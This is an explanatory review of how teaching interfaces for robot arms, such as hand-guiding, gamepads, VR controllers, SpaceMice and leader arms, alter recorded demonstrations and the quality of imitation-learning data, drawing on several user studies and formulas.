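# Demonstration quality when people teach robots through unfamiliar interfaces

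## Robot demonstrations and how they are recorded

Learning from demonstration programs a robot by example. A person, called the operator, guides the robot through a task while a computer logs what the robot senses and how it moves. A learning algorithm then fits a general rule to the logs. A demonstration is one recorded attempt at the task, stored as a sequence of observations (camera images, joint angles, the opening of the gripper) and actions. The interface is everything between the operator's intention and the stored file: the control device, the display, the mapping from hand movement to robot movement, and the sensors.

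The choice of interface changes the recorded demonstration even when the task stays the same. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm to pick up a measuring probe, touch it to a point on a task board and drop it into a bowl. Each person taught the task both by guiding the arm by hand and by using a gamepad, which requires separate commands for shifting and for turning the gripper. Hand-guided demonstrations lasted 19.5 seconds on average, and gamepad demonstrations lasted 39.2 seconds. When the robot replayed the recordings, it completed the task in 83.0% of the hand-guided cases and 80.3% of the gamepad cases. These success rates alone would not show how the paths differed. Gamepad paths broke up into short segments because the operators had to work out which button to press next. The task did not call for these segments,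 but nothing in the recording marks them as a side effect of the gamepad.

### What each device stores as the action

In kinesthetic teaching, the operator guides the arm by hand. The motors support the arm's weight but otherwise yield, and the robot records its joint angles, gripper pose and gripper opening as it moves. As *DexDirect* (2026) points out, this has the advantage that the robot has physically reached every configuration in the log. However, the log contains no commands, because the robot's controller was not driving the arm. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) supplies the missing commands by resetting the scene and having the robot follow the recorded poses. The action at each moment is the recorded pose minus the robot's actual pose. The replay also produces camera images without the operator's hand in them. This method works well in free space, but when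 the task involves pressing on something, the robot may stop short of the recorded pose because the log does not include how hard the person pushed.

A leader arm makes the replay unnecessary. The operator moves the leader by hand and the working robot, called the follower, copies it joint by joint, so the leader's joint positions can be recorded directly as commands. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples: ALOHA, a two-armed system, and GELLO, a cheap 3D-printed replica of the target arm. The drawback is that the hardware often fits only one model of robot.

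VR controllers, phones and the SpaceMouse (a small knob that the user pushes and twists) fit almost any arm, because they command the gripper and leave it to software to work out the joint angles. They differ in what the hand has to do. In the VR system that Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, built, the position command at each step is

action = α × (hand position now − hand position one step earlier)

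where α is a scaling factor. A separate formula handles rotation, measured from a reference orientation that the operator sets with a button. The SpaceMouse reads a velocity along or around six axes, and software multiplies it by a scaling factor to get a change of pose. To move the gripper 10 cm with a VR controller at α = 1, the operator moves a hand 10 cm. With a SpaceMouse set to 5 cm per second, the operator holds the knob over for two seconds and lets go. Both end up in the file as a string of small pose changes, although one began as a displacement and the other as a speed. Phones belong with the VR controllers in this respect: *FOMI* (2026) lists both as devices that control the pose of the gripper, in contrast to the joint mapping of leader arms.

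Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot present. The original design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), is a printed gripper with a camera at the wrist, which the operator carries to wherever the task is. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) describes how software later reconstructs the gripper's path from the video and an inertial sensor, and reads the width of the jaws from markers on the fingers. The stored action is therefore an estimate, and the reconstruction often fails. The same paper cites a finding that less than 60% of recordings from the original UMI survive processing. A robot may also be unable to repeat the motion. *FeasibleCap* (2026) notes that operators get no guidance on this while recording, and find out only when the filtering or the replay fails.

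### Copying actions and inferring goals

Imitation learning uses the file to train a policy, meaning a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. In its plainest form, behavioral cloning, the training procedure adjusts the policy π until it gives high probability to the action a that the operator took in each recorded state s. Formally, it minimizes

−(1/|D|) Σ log π(a | s)

over all the state–action pairs in the dataset D. Nothing in this sum refers to the task. A wrong turn and the correction that follows it count as targets in exactly the way the grasp does. The method also has a well-known weakness, which Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, take as their starting point: a small error puts the robot in a state slightly outside the recordings, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

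Reward learning, also called inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goal behind the actions. It represents the goal as a reward function r, which assigns a score to every trajectory (a complete path through the task), and looks for the scores that would make the operator's behavior sensible. This needs an assumption about how people's behavior relates to their goals. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, on which people choose better options exponentially more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for demonstrations as

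P(ξ | r) = exp(β × r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β × r(ξ′))

where ξ is the trajectory the operator gave and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the operator could have given. In short, P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × reward).

The parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing one of the best trajectories approaches 1. Suppose the probe can reach the board by only two routes, a direct one with reward 2 and a roundabout one with reward 1. The model gives the direct route a probability of 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that a person is satisfied with an average reward within ε of the best possible, and that their choices are otherwise as random as that allows. A larger ε gives a smaller β.

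To learn from a demonstration, the algorithm starts with a prior belief over reward functions. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that the formula assigns to the observed trajectory under that function. Reward functions that make the operator's path a good choice become more probable relative to those that make it a poor one. β determines how fast these probabilities change, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that setting it too high is particularly harmful.

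The Boltzmann model's predictions depend on which alternatives are included in the sum in the denominator. *LESS is More* (2020) gives an example in which one path leads left and three similar, equally good paths lead right. The model puts the chance of going left at 25% because it counts each path separately, though half would be the natural answer. A demonstration doesn't record the list of alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get it wrong. The interface affects which alternatives belong on that list. For example, someone working a gamepad one command at a time can't make a smooth diagonal sweep that combines shifting and turning. A learner that includes the sweep in the sum treats the operator as having rejected it.

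### Where interface artifacts come from

Whichever use the data serves, the learner wants the operator's own way of acting and gets it only after the device has altered it. Li and colleagues express this in one line. Write π_H for the policy in the operator's head, ρ for the physics of the robot and its surroundings, and x for the device. The recorded pairs then follow

(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

where φₓ is a "control modality modifier", a function that stands for the biases of device x. Their example is that joystick-style controllers make straight lines easy, so straight lines turn up in the data whether or not the operator cared about them. The formula also makes the difficulty plain. A staircase-shaped path may come from a gamepad operator who wanted a diagonal, or from a hand-guiding operator who wanted a staircase. Different combinations of π_H and φ can produce the same file, and a learner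 needs some knowledge of the device or the operator to tell them apart.

An interface artifact is a feature of a demonstration that comes from the device, or from inexperience with it, and is unrelated to the operator's goal. The symbol φ can cover artifacts with different causes. It helps to separate inexperience, device limits and gaps in the recording, because each needs a different repair.

Operators improve with practice. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) studied the logs of a very large collection effort and followed six operators who worked through a flat screen. They began at roughly 180 to 400 successful items per effective hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. These rates measure speed, so they cannot establish that the recordings improved in every other way. In the same logs, novices tended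 to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators more often overlapped the movements. Vanc and colleagues saw a similar change on a much smaller scale. When their participants repeated a demonstration, the later attempt was typically more direct and more reliable. Operators using handheld grippers can also learn through practice what sort of motion a robot could follow, according to *RUMI* (2026), but without feedback some of what they record is still unusable.

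A device's limits remain after a novice becomes an expert. In the Maniformer study, an experienced operator opened a door using two kinds of control. Stiff position control drives the gripper toward the commanded position even when the hinge pulls it elsewhere, while force control lets the gripper yield. In 30 trials of each, the operator succeeded 83.3% of the time with position control and every time with force control. In representative trials, the peak contact force was 120.5 newtons with position control and 34.6 newtons with force control.

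Zhou and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when 25 people tried to flip an object in a pan, which takes a sudden turn of the wrist. The participants succeeded in 31.2% of attempts with a VR controller and in none with a SpaceMouse. Most had little experience with robots, and all used the SpaceMouse second, so the result does not show that an expert would fail too. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the device, which outputs a smoothed velocity and so flattens a sudden push into uniform motion.

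Recordings would have gaps even with a perfect operator and a perfect device. The Maniformer paper describes an operator who closes the gripper after checking the object from the side, while the only recorded camera has a blocked view from the front. In the data, the gripper closes for no visible reason. This is an observation mismatch, a difference between what the operator could perceive and what the policy receives as input. The unrecorded push in kinesthetic teaching is a gap in the action data, because the operator's hand supplied a force but the file contains only positions.

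The same symptom can have several causes. An operator who pauses for two seconds before a grasp may be searching for a button, waiting for delayed video to catch up, or looking around an obstacle that blocks the robot's camera. Practice would eliminate the searching, and a faster video link would eliminate the waiting. Looking around the obstacle is useful behavior, so the remedy there is to record what the operator saw.

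### What counts as a good demonstration

The obvious test of a demonstration is success: did the probe touch the point and end up in the bowl? It is a necessary test, but a weak one. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, built a system to coach new operators, and the problem that prompted it was that novices often complete the task with inefficient motion, repeated corrections or joints close to their limits. (Teleoperation means controlling a robot through a separate device, as with everything described above except hand-guiding and handheld grippers.)

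Efficiency is about how the operator got there. Time and path length are the simplest measures. Narayanan and colleagues add several that a computer can take from the robot's own signals:

- jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, adjusted for the duration and top speed of the episode
- stalling, the fraction of time steps in which the command is close to zero
- gripper chatter, the number of times per second that the gripper command switches between open and closed
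- saturation, the share of time that commands spend close to the ends of their range

A 20-second demonstration with one grasp and one release has a chatter of 0.1 per second. If the operator fumbles and switches the gripper six times, the chatter is 0.3 per second. The acceptable level depends on the task, so the system sets its thresholds from expert demonstrations of the same task.

Learnability is harder to see in a single recording, because it depends on what a particular algorithm can do with the whole dataset. Belkhale and colleagues define the quality of a dataset by how closely the trained policy stays to the states that the demonstrator visited: the larger the drift, the lower the quality. They then prove a limit on the drift. If a task lasts H steps, and d_t is the average gap between the policy's choice of action and the demonstrator's at step t, then

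drift ≤ (1/H) Σ (H − t) × d_t

with both drift and gap measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The factor H − t is the time left to go. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the very start weighs ten times as much as the same mismatch at step 90. Shorter demonstrations help too, as long as haste does not widen the gap at each step.

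This definition compares the policy with the demonstrator, not with the task. If an operator makes the same needless detour every time, the demonstrations may be successful and perfectly learnable, but the robot will learn the detour. This is a good reason to keep efficiency as a separate standard.

Two properties of a dataset bear on learnability, and both can be estimated without training anything. Action consistency is how similar the recorded actions are in similar situations. Li and colleagues measure its opposite, action variance:

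action variance = (1/|D|) Σ (a − ā)²

Here ā is the average action over the K recorded states nearest to the state in which the operator took action a. Suppose K = 3, each record counts as one of its own neighbors, and a dataset holds three records of the gripper at almost the same spot in front of the probe. If the forward steps are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 cm, the average is 1.0, the squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, and the variance is about 0.007. If a hesitant operator records 0, 1 and 2 cm (a pause, an ordinary step and a lunge), the average is still 1.0 but the variance is about 0.67, a hundred times higher, and a policy trained on these records has three conflicting actions for almost the same state.

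The measure can misjudge demonstrations. Li and colleagues compute nearness from the robot's posture and leave out the camera images, so two demonstrations with the probe in different places can look inconsistent even when both operators did the right thing. The measure also covers only one step at a time. Belkhale and colleagues applied a similar measure, which groups all states within a fixed distance, to recordings of people fitting a square nut onto a peg in simulation. Policies trained on the better operators' data succeeded 36% of the time and those trained on the worst operators' data 2%, but the action variances were nearly the same, at 0.062 and 0.061. The worst operators had grasped the nut in various places instead of by its handle, and Belkhale and colleagues suspect that such a difference shows up only over many steps.

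State diversity is how wide a range of situations the demonstrations cover. Li and colleagues estimate it from the variance of neighboring states, while Belkhale and colleagues use the share of the dataset that lies close to a typical state, with a smaller share meaning more diversity. A policy that drifts off course does better if some demonstration covers the situation it ends up in. But if the number of demonstrations is fixed, too much diversity leaves only a few for each situation. In the nut task, Belkhale and colleagues generated 200 demonstrations with a scripted controller while random disturbances pushed the robot. When they doubled the disturbance from its lowest level, the success rate of the trained policy rose from 55.7% to 69.7%. At the highest level, it fell to 31.3%.

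The source of the variety matters as much as the amount. In a simpler simulation, where a point steers around an obstacle, Belkhale and colleagues compared two ways of reaching the same spread of states. In one they disturbed the environment and let the demonstrator respond correctly, and in the other they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions. At the highest noise level, with only ten demonstrations, policies trained in the disturbed environment succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for policies trained on the noisy demonstrator. With a thousand demonstrations the gap shrank to four percentage points, because the noise averages out when there is enough data. An operator struggling with an unfamiliar joystick is closer to the noisy demonstrator. Overshoots carry the arm into new states, but the operator may not have intended the actions recorded there.

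## How control devices change the recorded motion

*The Benefits of Teaching Robots using VR Demonstrations* (Jackson, Northcutt and Sukthankar, 2018) warned that interface artifacts can enter training data unnoticed. *The benefits of immersive demonstrations for teaching robots* (2019), by the same researchers, repeated the warning and compared two policies. One was trained on demonstrations from people who used their own bodies in a VR system, and the other on demonstrations from people who held a PlayStation 3 gamepad and watched a monitor. The VR demonstrations were better training data, but the two groups had different displays as well as different control devices, so the result can't show which of the two mattered.

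Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, came closer to isolating the interface. Sixteen people, from eye surgeons to complete novices, steered an instrument to five targets on the retina of a simulated eye, both by hand and through a pen-like device that drove a robot. The robot held the same instrument, which entered the eye through the same opening. In the main trials everyone reached all five targets both ways, so success labels would not distinguish the two sets of recordings, but the motion was very different. On the fourth attempt, the median time was 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds through the device, and the median number of separate movements rose from 16.5 to 58.

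Some of this fragmentation came from the controls. Participants held a button down to aim the instrument and released it to push the instrument in or pull it out. Five targets require roughly five to ten press-and-release cycles, but the median was 29 per trial. For 40% of the trial time, participants commanded neither kind of motion. They may have been looking, shifting their grip or hesitating, but the logs don't show which.

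Pauses probably account for a good part of the longer times, which Hoxha and colleagues attribute to the robot's speed limit. The robot could turn the instrument at up to 1.5° per second, while the participants' hands reached 14.4° per second. However, the controller was at its limit in a median of only 6% and 12% of control steps on its two aiming axes. Hoxha and colleagues also note that the shorter path and lower average speed together predict the observed duration almost exactly. This is weak evidence for their explanation because average speed already includes the pauses, so the calculation would be about right whatever the cause.

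With practice, the gap in completion time shrank by 27 seconds per trial and the gap in the number of separate movements shrank by 14 per trial, with no sign of leveling off over four trials. The gaps in speed and in the range of angles covered did not detectably change. This is consistent with inexperience causing much of the fragmentation and the hardware setting the speed and range.

Hoxha and colleagues also found that comparing devices by path length can make motion recorded through a slow interface look less direct than it was. Small errors in each recorded position add up, and a slow demonstration contains more positions. When they rebuilt the path from the simulator's exported positions, it was 5% too long for manual trials and 29% too long for teleoperated ones.

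### Position control and velocity control

The VR controller uses position control, which turns hand displacement into gripper displacement. The SpaceMouse uses velocity control, which turns a push into a speed. The device often determines which type of control is used. A SpaceMouse's knob travels only a few millimeters, far too little to map onto an arm's reach. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), which describes how people can rescue stuck laboratory robots remotely, gives this kind of mismatch as the reason for using velocity control.

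The operator of a velocity device has to judge when to stop as well as where. At 5 cm per second, letting go a fifth of a second late carries the gripper 1 cm too far. If the operator then pauses and nudges it back, the recording contains an overshoot, a stop and a reversal. The operator can avoid the overshoot by approaching in short taps, but then the recording contains a series of starts and stops. Controlling orientation makes the task harder because it adds three rotations to the three directions of travel. *GHOST in the Robots* (2026) describes velocity devices as less intuitive for this reason, and one participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues called rotation with the SpaceMouse "very unpredictable".

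In the same study, the choice of device mattered more on tasks that demanded one continuous motion. On two static tasks, which the 25 participants could do in slow steps, success rates with the VR controller and the SpaceMouse were similar, at 94.0% and 84.0% on one task and 77.7% and 76.7% on the other. Neither difference was statistically significant. The continuous tasks were the pan flip, where no one succeeded with the SpaceMouse, and pulling a sheet of paper from under a standing bottle, where participants succeeded in 50.9% of attempts with the VR controller and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse.

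The failures also differed by device. People using the VR controller often pulled the paper but moved so abruptly that they tripped the robot's speed limit, while people using the SpaceMouse often triggered its self-collision protection before they reached the paper. Position control copies a jerk of the hand as faithfully as a well-aimed flick, and three participants complained that the VR controller transferred too much momentum.

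Participants always used the SpaceMouse second, so they already knew the tasks, which should have helped, but they may also have been tired. Zhou and colleagues did not log trajectories, so they based their explanation, that the SpaceMouse smooths away sudden pushes, on how the device works and which attempts failed.

### Absolute and relative mapping

With position control, the operator's hand can run out of room to move. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* compares two ways of handling this. In the first, absolute mapping, each hand pose corresponds to one gripper pose after fixed scaling. The operator never has to reset anything, but the gripper can reach only as far as the scaled range of a human arm, unless the robot's waist or base extends its reach.

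Under relative mapping, the gripper copies changes in the hand's pose. The robot follows the hand only while the operator holds down a clutch button. Operators can release the button to return their hand to a comfortable position while the robot stays still, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Each time they do this, they leave a pause in the demonstration and split one continuous motion into several.

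Rotation is affected most because a wrist has a limited range of motion. If an operator can comfortably turn a controller 60° at a time and the mapping is one to one, a half-turn takes three twists with two re-grips between them. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues found rotation with a VR controller unintuitive because they had to keep resetting the reference pose.

Aoki and Itadera (2026), in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, compared how well people controlled a robot arm with a VR controller and with a 3D mouse (a SpaceMouse-type device). They asked 23 people to push as many buttons and turn as many knobs as they could in three minutes. Everyone had practiced both tasks on both devices in an earlier session, and Aoki and Itadera varied the order of the devices. People pushed more buttons with the VR controller but completed more 180° knob turns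 with the 3D mouse. The advantage was 0.96 standard deviations for the buttons and 0.69 for the knobs, based on how much the difference between devices varied from person to person.

The results differed because the VR controller required large or segmented twists of the wrist, and people easily drifted off the knob's axis. With the 3D mouse, they could hold a small deflection while the robot kept turning. Aoki and Itadera had tuned both devices so that similar inputs produced similar speeds, which makes it less likely that one was set to run faster. They counted successes but did not analyze the paths, so the description of segmented twists comes from their own account of the sessions.

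The Maniformer team, which runs large-scale data collection for the robot company AgiBot, recommends absolute mapping for long continuous motions and relative mapping when the range is small or operators move around a lot. This advice seems sensible, but the team supports it only with sample replays and working experience, not a measured comparison.

Software can remove some evidence of re-gripping from a recording. In the system that *Imp-ACT* (2026) describes, releasing the clutch also pauses the recording, so it omits the time the operator spends moving their hand back. The operator still stops the arm before each release and restarts it afterwards, so the recording contains stops with no visible reason.

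### Switching between body parts

A robot with a mobile base, a waist, a head and two arms has more parts to control than an operator has hands. The simplest solution is to use one pair of controllers for each part in turn. The operator drives the base, switches mode, bends the waist, switches again, adjusts the camera and then reaches. Only one part moves at a time, so the recording shows an arm staying still for seconds at a time in the middle of a task.

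The Maniformer team timed two tasks under three control configurations, running each configuration 30 times per task. In configuration A, the hand controllers drove every part of the body. In B, software calculated the waist motion from the intended positions of the hands and head. C also did this, and let the operator's headset steer the base and the head. In the first task, the operator picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time fell from 35.7 seconds in A to 26.7 in B and 16.7 in C. In the second, the operator wiped two separate spots on a table, and the median fell from 27.0 seconds in A to 19.3 in B and 15.3 in C.

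With a better interface, the floor-pick demonstration took less than half as long as it did under configuration A. A policy trained on the configuration A recording would treat most of the extra time as part of the task.

*Pixel* (2026), which presents a wheeled robot with two arms, seems at first to contradict this result. Twelve people with varying experience tried several ways of controlling the robot, after five minutes of practice with each. These included two VR modes, one that moved the base with thumbsticks and one that made it follow the operator's body as they walked and turned. Most participants ranked body tracking last, although it sounds more natural. It was also the slowest method on a task of driving to a couch and standing the pillows upright, averaging 52.1 seconds against 39.0 with thumbsticks. Participants said the thumbsticks let them place the base more precisely.

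The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. The thumbstick mode in *Pixel* already let people drive with their thumbs while they moved the arms with their hands, and software coordinated the torso, so little was left for them to do in sequence. Body tracking made steering the base less precise without letting the operator control any additional part at the same time. The benefit in the Maniformer experiment probably came from eliminating mode switches, which can also be done without a headset.

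### Delay

Operators steer by watching the robot move. If the video is delayed, the operator keeps pushing after the gripper has reached its target, sees the overshoot, waits for the picture to settle and then corrects. The recording then contains the same overshoot and reversal as when an operator releases a SpaceMouse too late.

The Maniformer team breaks the total delay into parts:

T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max T_i + T_video

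T_ctrl is the time the command takes to travel, T_proc is the time to process it, T_i is the response time of each robot part the task needs, and T_video is the time until the picture comes back. The formula assumes that all the parts start to respond together, so only the slowest one adds to the total. Suppose the command takes 20 ms, processing 30 ms and video 60 ms, while the arm responds in 80 ms and the gripper in 150 ms. The total is 260 ms. Halving the arm's response time would not change this, because the operator still has to wait for the gripper.

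A filter that smooths hand tremor can delay the motion by more than 200 ms at some frequencies, even if it takes less than 0.01 ms to compute, because it averages over recent input. The team therefore recommends measuring the time from the operator's command to the robot's motion.

The team tested the effect of delay by having operators move a simulated gripper to random target poses and adding delay on top of the system's own 33 ms. With a 2 cm target and no added delay, a demonstration took about 13 seconds on average. Adding 200 ms doubled that to 26 seconds, and adding 800 ms raised it to about 62 seconds, even though the operators were trying to do the same thing. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact values are rough, but the increase is far too large to be noise.

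The team advises keeping the delay below about 100 ms, where operators hardly notice it and reducing it further saves little time. Many working systems have longer delays. *MIRROR* (2026) reports about 170 ms from human motion to robot motion in its faster mode and about 250 ms in its slower one, and cites 340 and 373 ms for two earlier systems that also track the operator by camera. If the operator watches through a video link, the video adds its own delay.

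When control is delayed, a demonstration may look smooth, with no visible corrections, but be slower than the task requires. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people who drove a mobile robot slowed down as the delay grew, apparently to keep control. Their speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 ms of delay.

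Operators can adapt to lag so well that it barely shows in the usual measures. *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models via Time-Discrete and Time-Continuous Velocity Feedforward* (2026) cut the rate at which commands reached the robot to five per second. Completion times barely changed under ordinary position control, because the operator adjusted to the lag. But when the controller also received the target's speed, operators finished faster at every update rate tested. *ExtremControl* (2026) explains that such a signal lets the robot react without first falling behind the target, and reports that the lag shrank roughly in proportion to the signal's strength.

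A short delay can improve demonstrations on some robots, however. *OpenHLM* (2026) collected demonstrations with a walking humanoid whose balance controller works better when it receives a little of the coming motion in advance, which requires the robot to trail behind the operator. The study tried delays of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, collecting 40 demonstrations at each setting and training one policy on each set. Operators preferred zero delay while the robot stood still, but at that setting the robot stuttered and stomped when it walked, both during collection and under the trained policy. A delay of 0.2 seconds gave high-quality demonstrations on all the later tasks. The best delay may well become shorter as balance controllers improve.

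### Missing touch

A person wiping a whiteboard by hand can feel the board and press just hard enough, but usually feels nothing when wiping it through a VR controller. *Immersive Demonstrations are the Key to Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that many teleoperation systems give no sense of touch, which makes the demonstrations imperfect and sometimes unsafe. In the experiment, ten people picked up and placed objects with and without force feedback on the hand. With feedback, they gripped more lightly and more evenly, and their recorded motions were quicker to execute. Demonstrations recorded without touch therefore tend to contain excess force and extra time, even in a simple task.

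When operators cannot feel contact, a stiff robot makes their errors worse. Under stiff position control, if the operator places the target a centimeter behind the whiteboard, the robot pushes hard against the board to reach it. The operator eventually notices, pulls back, loses contact and tries again. Under force control the robot yields, so a centimeter of error does little harm even though the operator still has no sense of touch.

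The door-opening trials described earlier were part of a larger experiment in which the Maniformer team compared the two kinds of control on four tasks, with the same number of trials for each.

| Task | Success, force control | Success, position control | Peak force, force control | Peak force, position control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 12.1 N | 11.2 N |
| Opening a door | 100% | 83.3% | 34.6 N | 120.5 N |
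| Wiping a whiteboard | 100% | 80.0% | 29.2 N | 94.4 N |
| Carrying a box, left hand | 100% | 86.7% | 32.7 N | 72.6 N |
| Carrying a box, right hand | (same trials) | (same trials) | 25.7 N | 85.3 N |

The control method made no difference in block stacking, which involves little contact. On the other tasks, position control failed four to six times in 30. The peak forces come from single representative trials, so they show the size of the effect but not how much it varies. The team says that stiff control makes operators correct their movements repeatedly, which is plausible, but it reports forces and successes, not the number of corrections. The operators were experienced, so the failures can't be explained by an unfamiliar device.

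The team reviewed 207,030 hours of its own collection records and judged that 18.5% of the time went to tasks that clearly need a yielding robot, such as opening doors and wiping. Another 38.7% went to tasks that would benefit from one, such as folding and pressing.

Operators who can't feel contact rely on other cues. Those in *Mind the Gap* (2026) used side views when inserting a plug and were told the weights of objects they had to sort by weight. *Imp-ACT* shows its operators the contact force as an arrow, which they can use to avoid letting go of an inserted part while the arm is still pressing. If they let go too early, the arm can lurch into whatever is next to it, and the recording will include the lurch.

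### From the device to the trained policy

Most device comparisons examine only the demonstrations, but Li and colleagues also trained policies on data from three interfaces: kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. They chose tasks with different demands. Opening a drawer requires careful alignment with the knob and then a straight pull. Flipping a glass requires a half-turn close to the limits of the arm's joints. Pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle requires force.

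One person, who had used none of the devices before, provided all the training data. After practicing equally with each device, the demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations per device and task, 900 in total. They switched devices after every ten demonstrations and marked the starting positions, so that neither growing skill nor a shifted bottle would favor one device. For each of the nine sets, Li and colleagues trained a diffusion policy, a model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of actions. They tested each policy 20 times, ten of them in situations outside the training data.

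Kinesthetic data produced the best policies for the drawer, by a wide margin, and for the glass. It did poorly on the pump, and the reason has little to do with the demonstrator. The trouble arose in the replay, which reproduces positions but not the force of the push. Suppose the demonstrator pressed the pump down 20 mm, and the arm, aiming for the same depth, stalls at 12 mm against the spring. The pump doesn't dispense, and the replay has failed. Without a force sensor, Li and colleagues had to work around this. They ran a second replay and added a correction. Leaving out the time indices, the command became

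action = (recorded pose − current pose) + λ × (recorded pose − pose reached in the first replay)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the second attempt aims λ × 8 mm deeper. This got the pump to work, but it doubled the replay time, and the resulting actions were very jerky and did not line up well with the path. A policy trained on the file learns those jerky commands. The demonstrator's push may have been perfectly smooth, because the artifact arose after they had let go of the arm.

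Li and colleagues also recruited 12 students. Half rated themselves as experts in training robot policies, and the rest had little or no experience. The participants practiced with each device until they felt ready and then recorded five successful demonstrations with it on each of two tasks. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching than with the other devices (p = 0.038), and they rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, though physically harder. Most nevertheless said they would use teleoperation to collect data on a large scale.

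Li and colleagues left the six non-expert students out of their analysis of data quality because the students' data were too noisy and differed too much from person to person. The analysis covers only the main demonstrator and the self-rated experts, so it can't show how much inexperience adds to the effect of the device. Kinesthetic teaching gave lower action variance and peak jerkiness than teleoperation for the drawer and the glass, but higher for the pump. Teleoperation covered a wider range of states. Part of that wider range seems to reflect difficulty with the device, since even the experts' teleoperated paths for the glass spread widely, and Li and colleagues describe the experts as struggling.

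The policy results therefore show how the devices affect one practiced person's data. This makes the devices easier to compare, because inexperience can't explain the differences. But the results provide little evidence about beginners, and a device that is fine for an expert may be much worse for them.

Because kinesthetic data were consistent and VR data were varied and less tiring to collect, Li and colleagues tried combining a small amount of kinesthetic data with a larger amount of VR data. On the drawer and the glass, policies trained on the mix did 20% better on average than policies trained on data from a single device. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations led to 15 successes in 20 tests (75%), against 14 (70%) for 100 kinesthetic ones, which is no real difference. This suggests that an operator can replace much of the tiring hand-guided work with VR demonstrations and lose little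 performance. Li and colleagues did not try the mix on the pump, where the kinesthetic data would have brought in the jerky replays.

### Why the rankings disagree

Vanc and colleagues provide a useful check on these results because they also studied kinesthetic teaching but measured success differently. Their eight participants taught a robot three tasks, including measuring with a probe, by guiding its arm, using a gamepad, and making hand gestures. For the gestures, a sensor tracked the participant's hand. Closing the hand engaged the robot, and opening it let the participant re-grip. Five of the eight had never used kinesthetic teaching, and seven had never controlled a robot by gesture. The study produced 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times.

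| Task | Measure | Kinesthetic | Gamepad | Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | Replay success | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| | Average length | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Measuring with a probe | Replay success | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| | Average length | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Wrapping a cable | Replay success | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| | Average length | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

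Kinesthetic teaching was the fastest on every task, and all participants found it the easiest. Even so, peg demonstrations recorded with the gamepad succeeded most often when replayed. The gamepad's limits suited this task, because picking up a peg takes a straight descent from above with hardly any turning, and a gamepad makes straight lines easy. However, each device had only 16 peg demonstrations, and replays of the same demonstration tend to succeed or fail together, so two poor recordings could account for the whole gap.

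When participants tried to turn the gripper precisely using gestures, the sensor sometimes lost track of their hand, and the path became erratic where the task needed the most care. Neither of the other methods had this problem. Even so, two participants said they would prefer gestures in future.

The two studies got different results for kinesthetic teaching on tasks that involve contact. It did best on cable wrapping, where the cable stays in contact with the fixture throughout, but did badly on the sanitizer pump. This is probably because the tasks require different amounts of force. A cable needs guiding more than pushing, so a replay that reproduces only positions can work, though more than 40% of the cable replays still failed. The pump resists being pressed, so reproducing positions isn't enough. The two studies also measured different things. Vanc and colleagues trained no policies,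 and a recording that replays well in the same scene may still be a poor example to learn from.

Results conflict more clearly in studies that compare VR controllers with the SpaceMouse. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 92% of participants preferred the VR controller. Its usability score was 79.1 out of 100, compared with 40.5 for the SpaceMouse, and its workload score was lower. In the study by Li and colleagues, most participants found the VR controller more mentally demanding and frustrating than both other devices. Aoki and Itadera found that workload was about the same for both devices on the button tasks but higher with VR on the knob tasks.

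Large rotations seem to account for much of this disagreement, though the studies differ in many ways. Every participant in the study by Li and colleagues had to turn a glass upside down, which requires re-gripping, as does turning the knobs. The pan flip that favored VR so strongly also involves turning, but it takes a single quick flick and no re-grip. A ranking that averages results across these motions depends mostly on which tasks the researchers picked.

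In *Pixel*, participants tidied pillows slightly faster with the leader arm than with VR and thumbsticks (35.3 seconds against 39.0), but VR was faster when they picked up two wine glasses and poured beads from one into the other (29.1 seconds against 36.9). Neither task required much force, and a leader arm that pushes back should help most on tasks that do.

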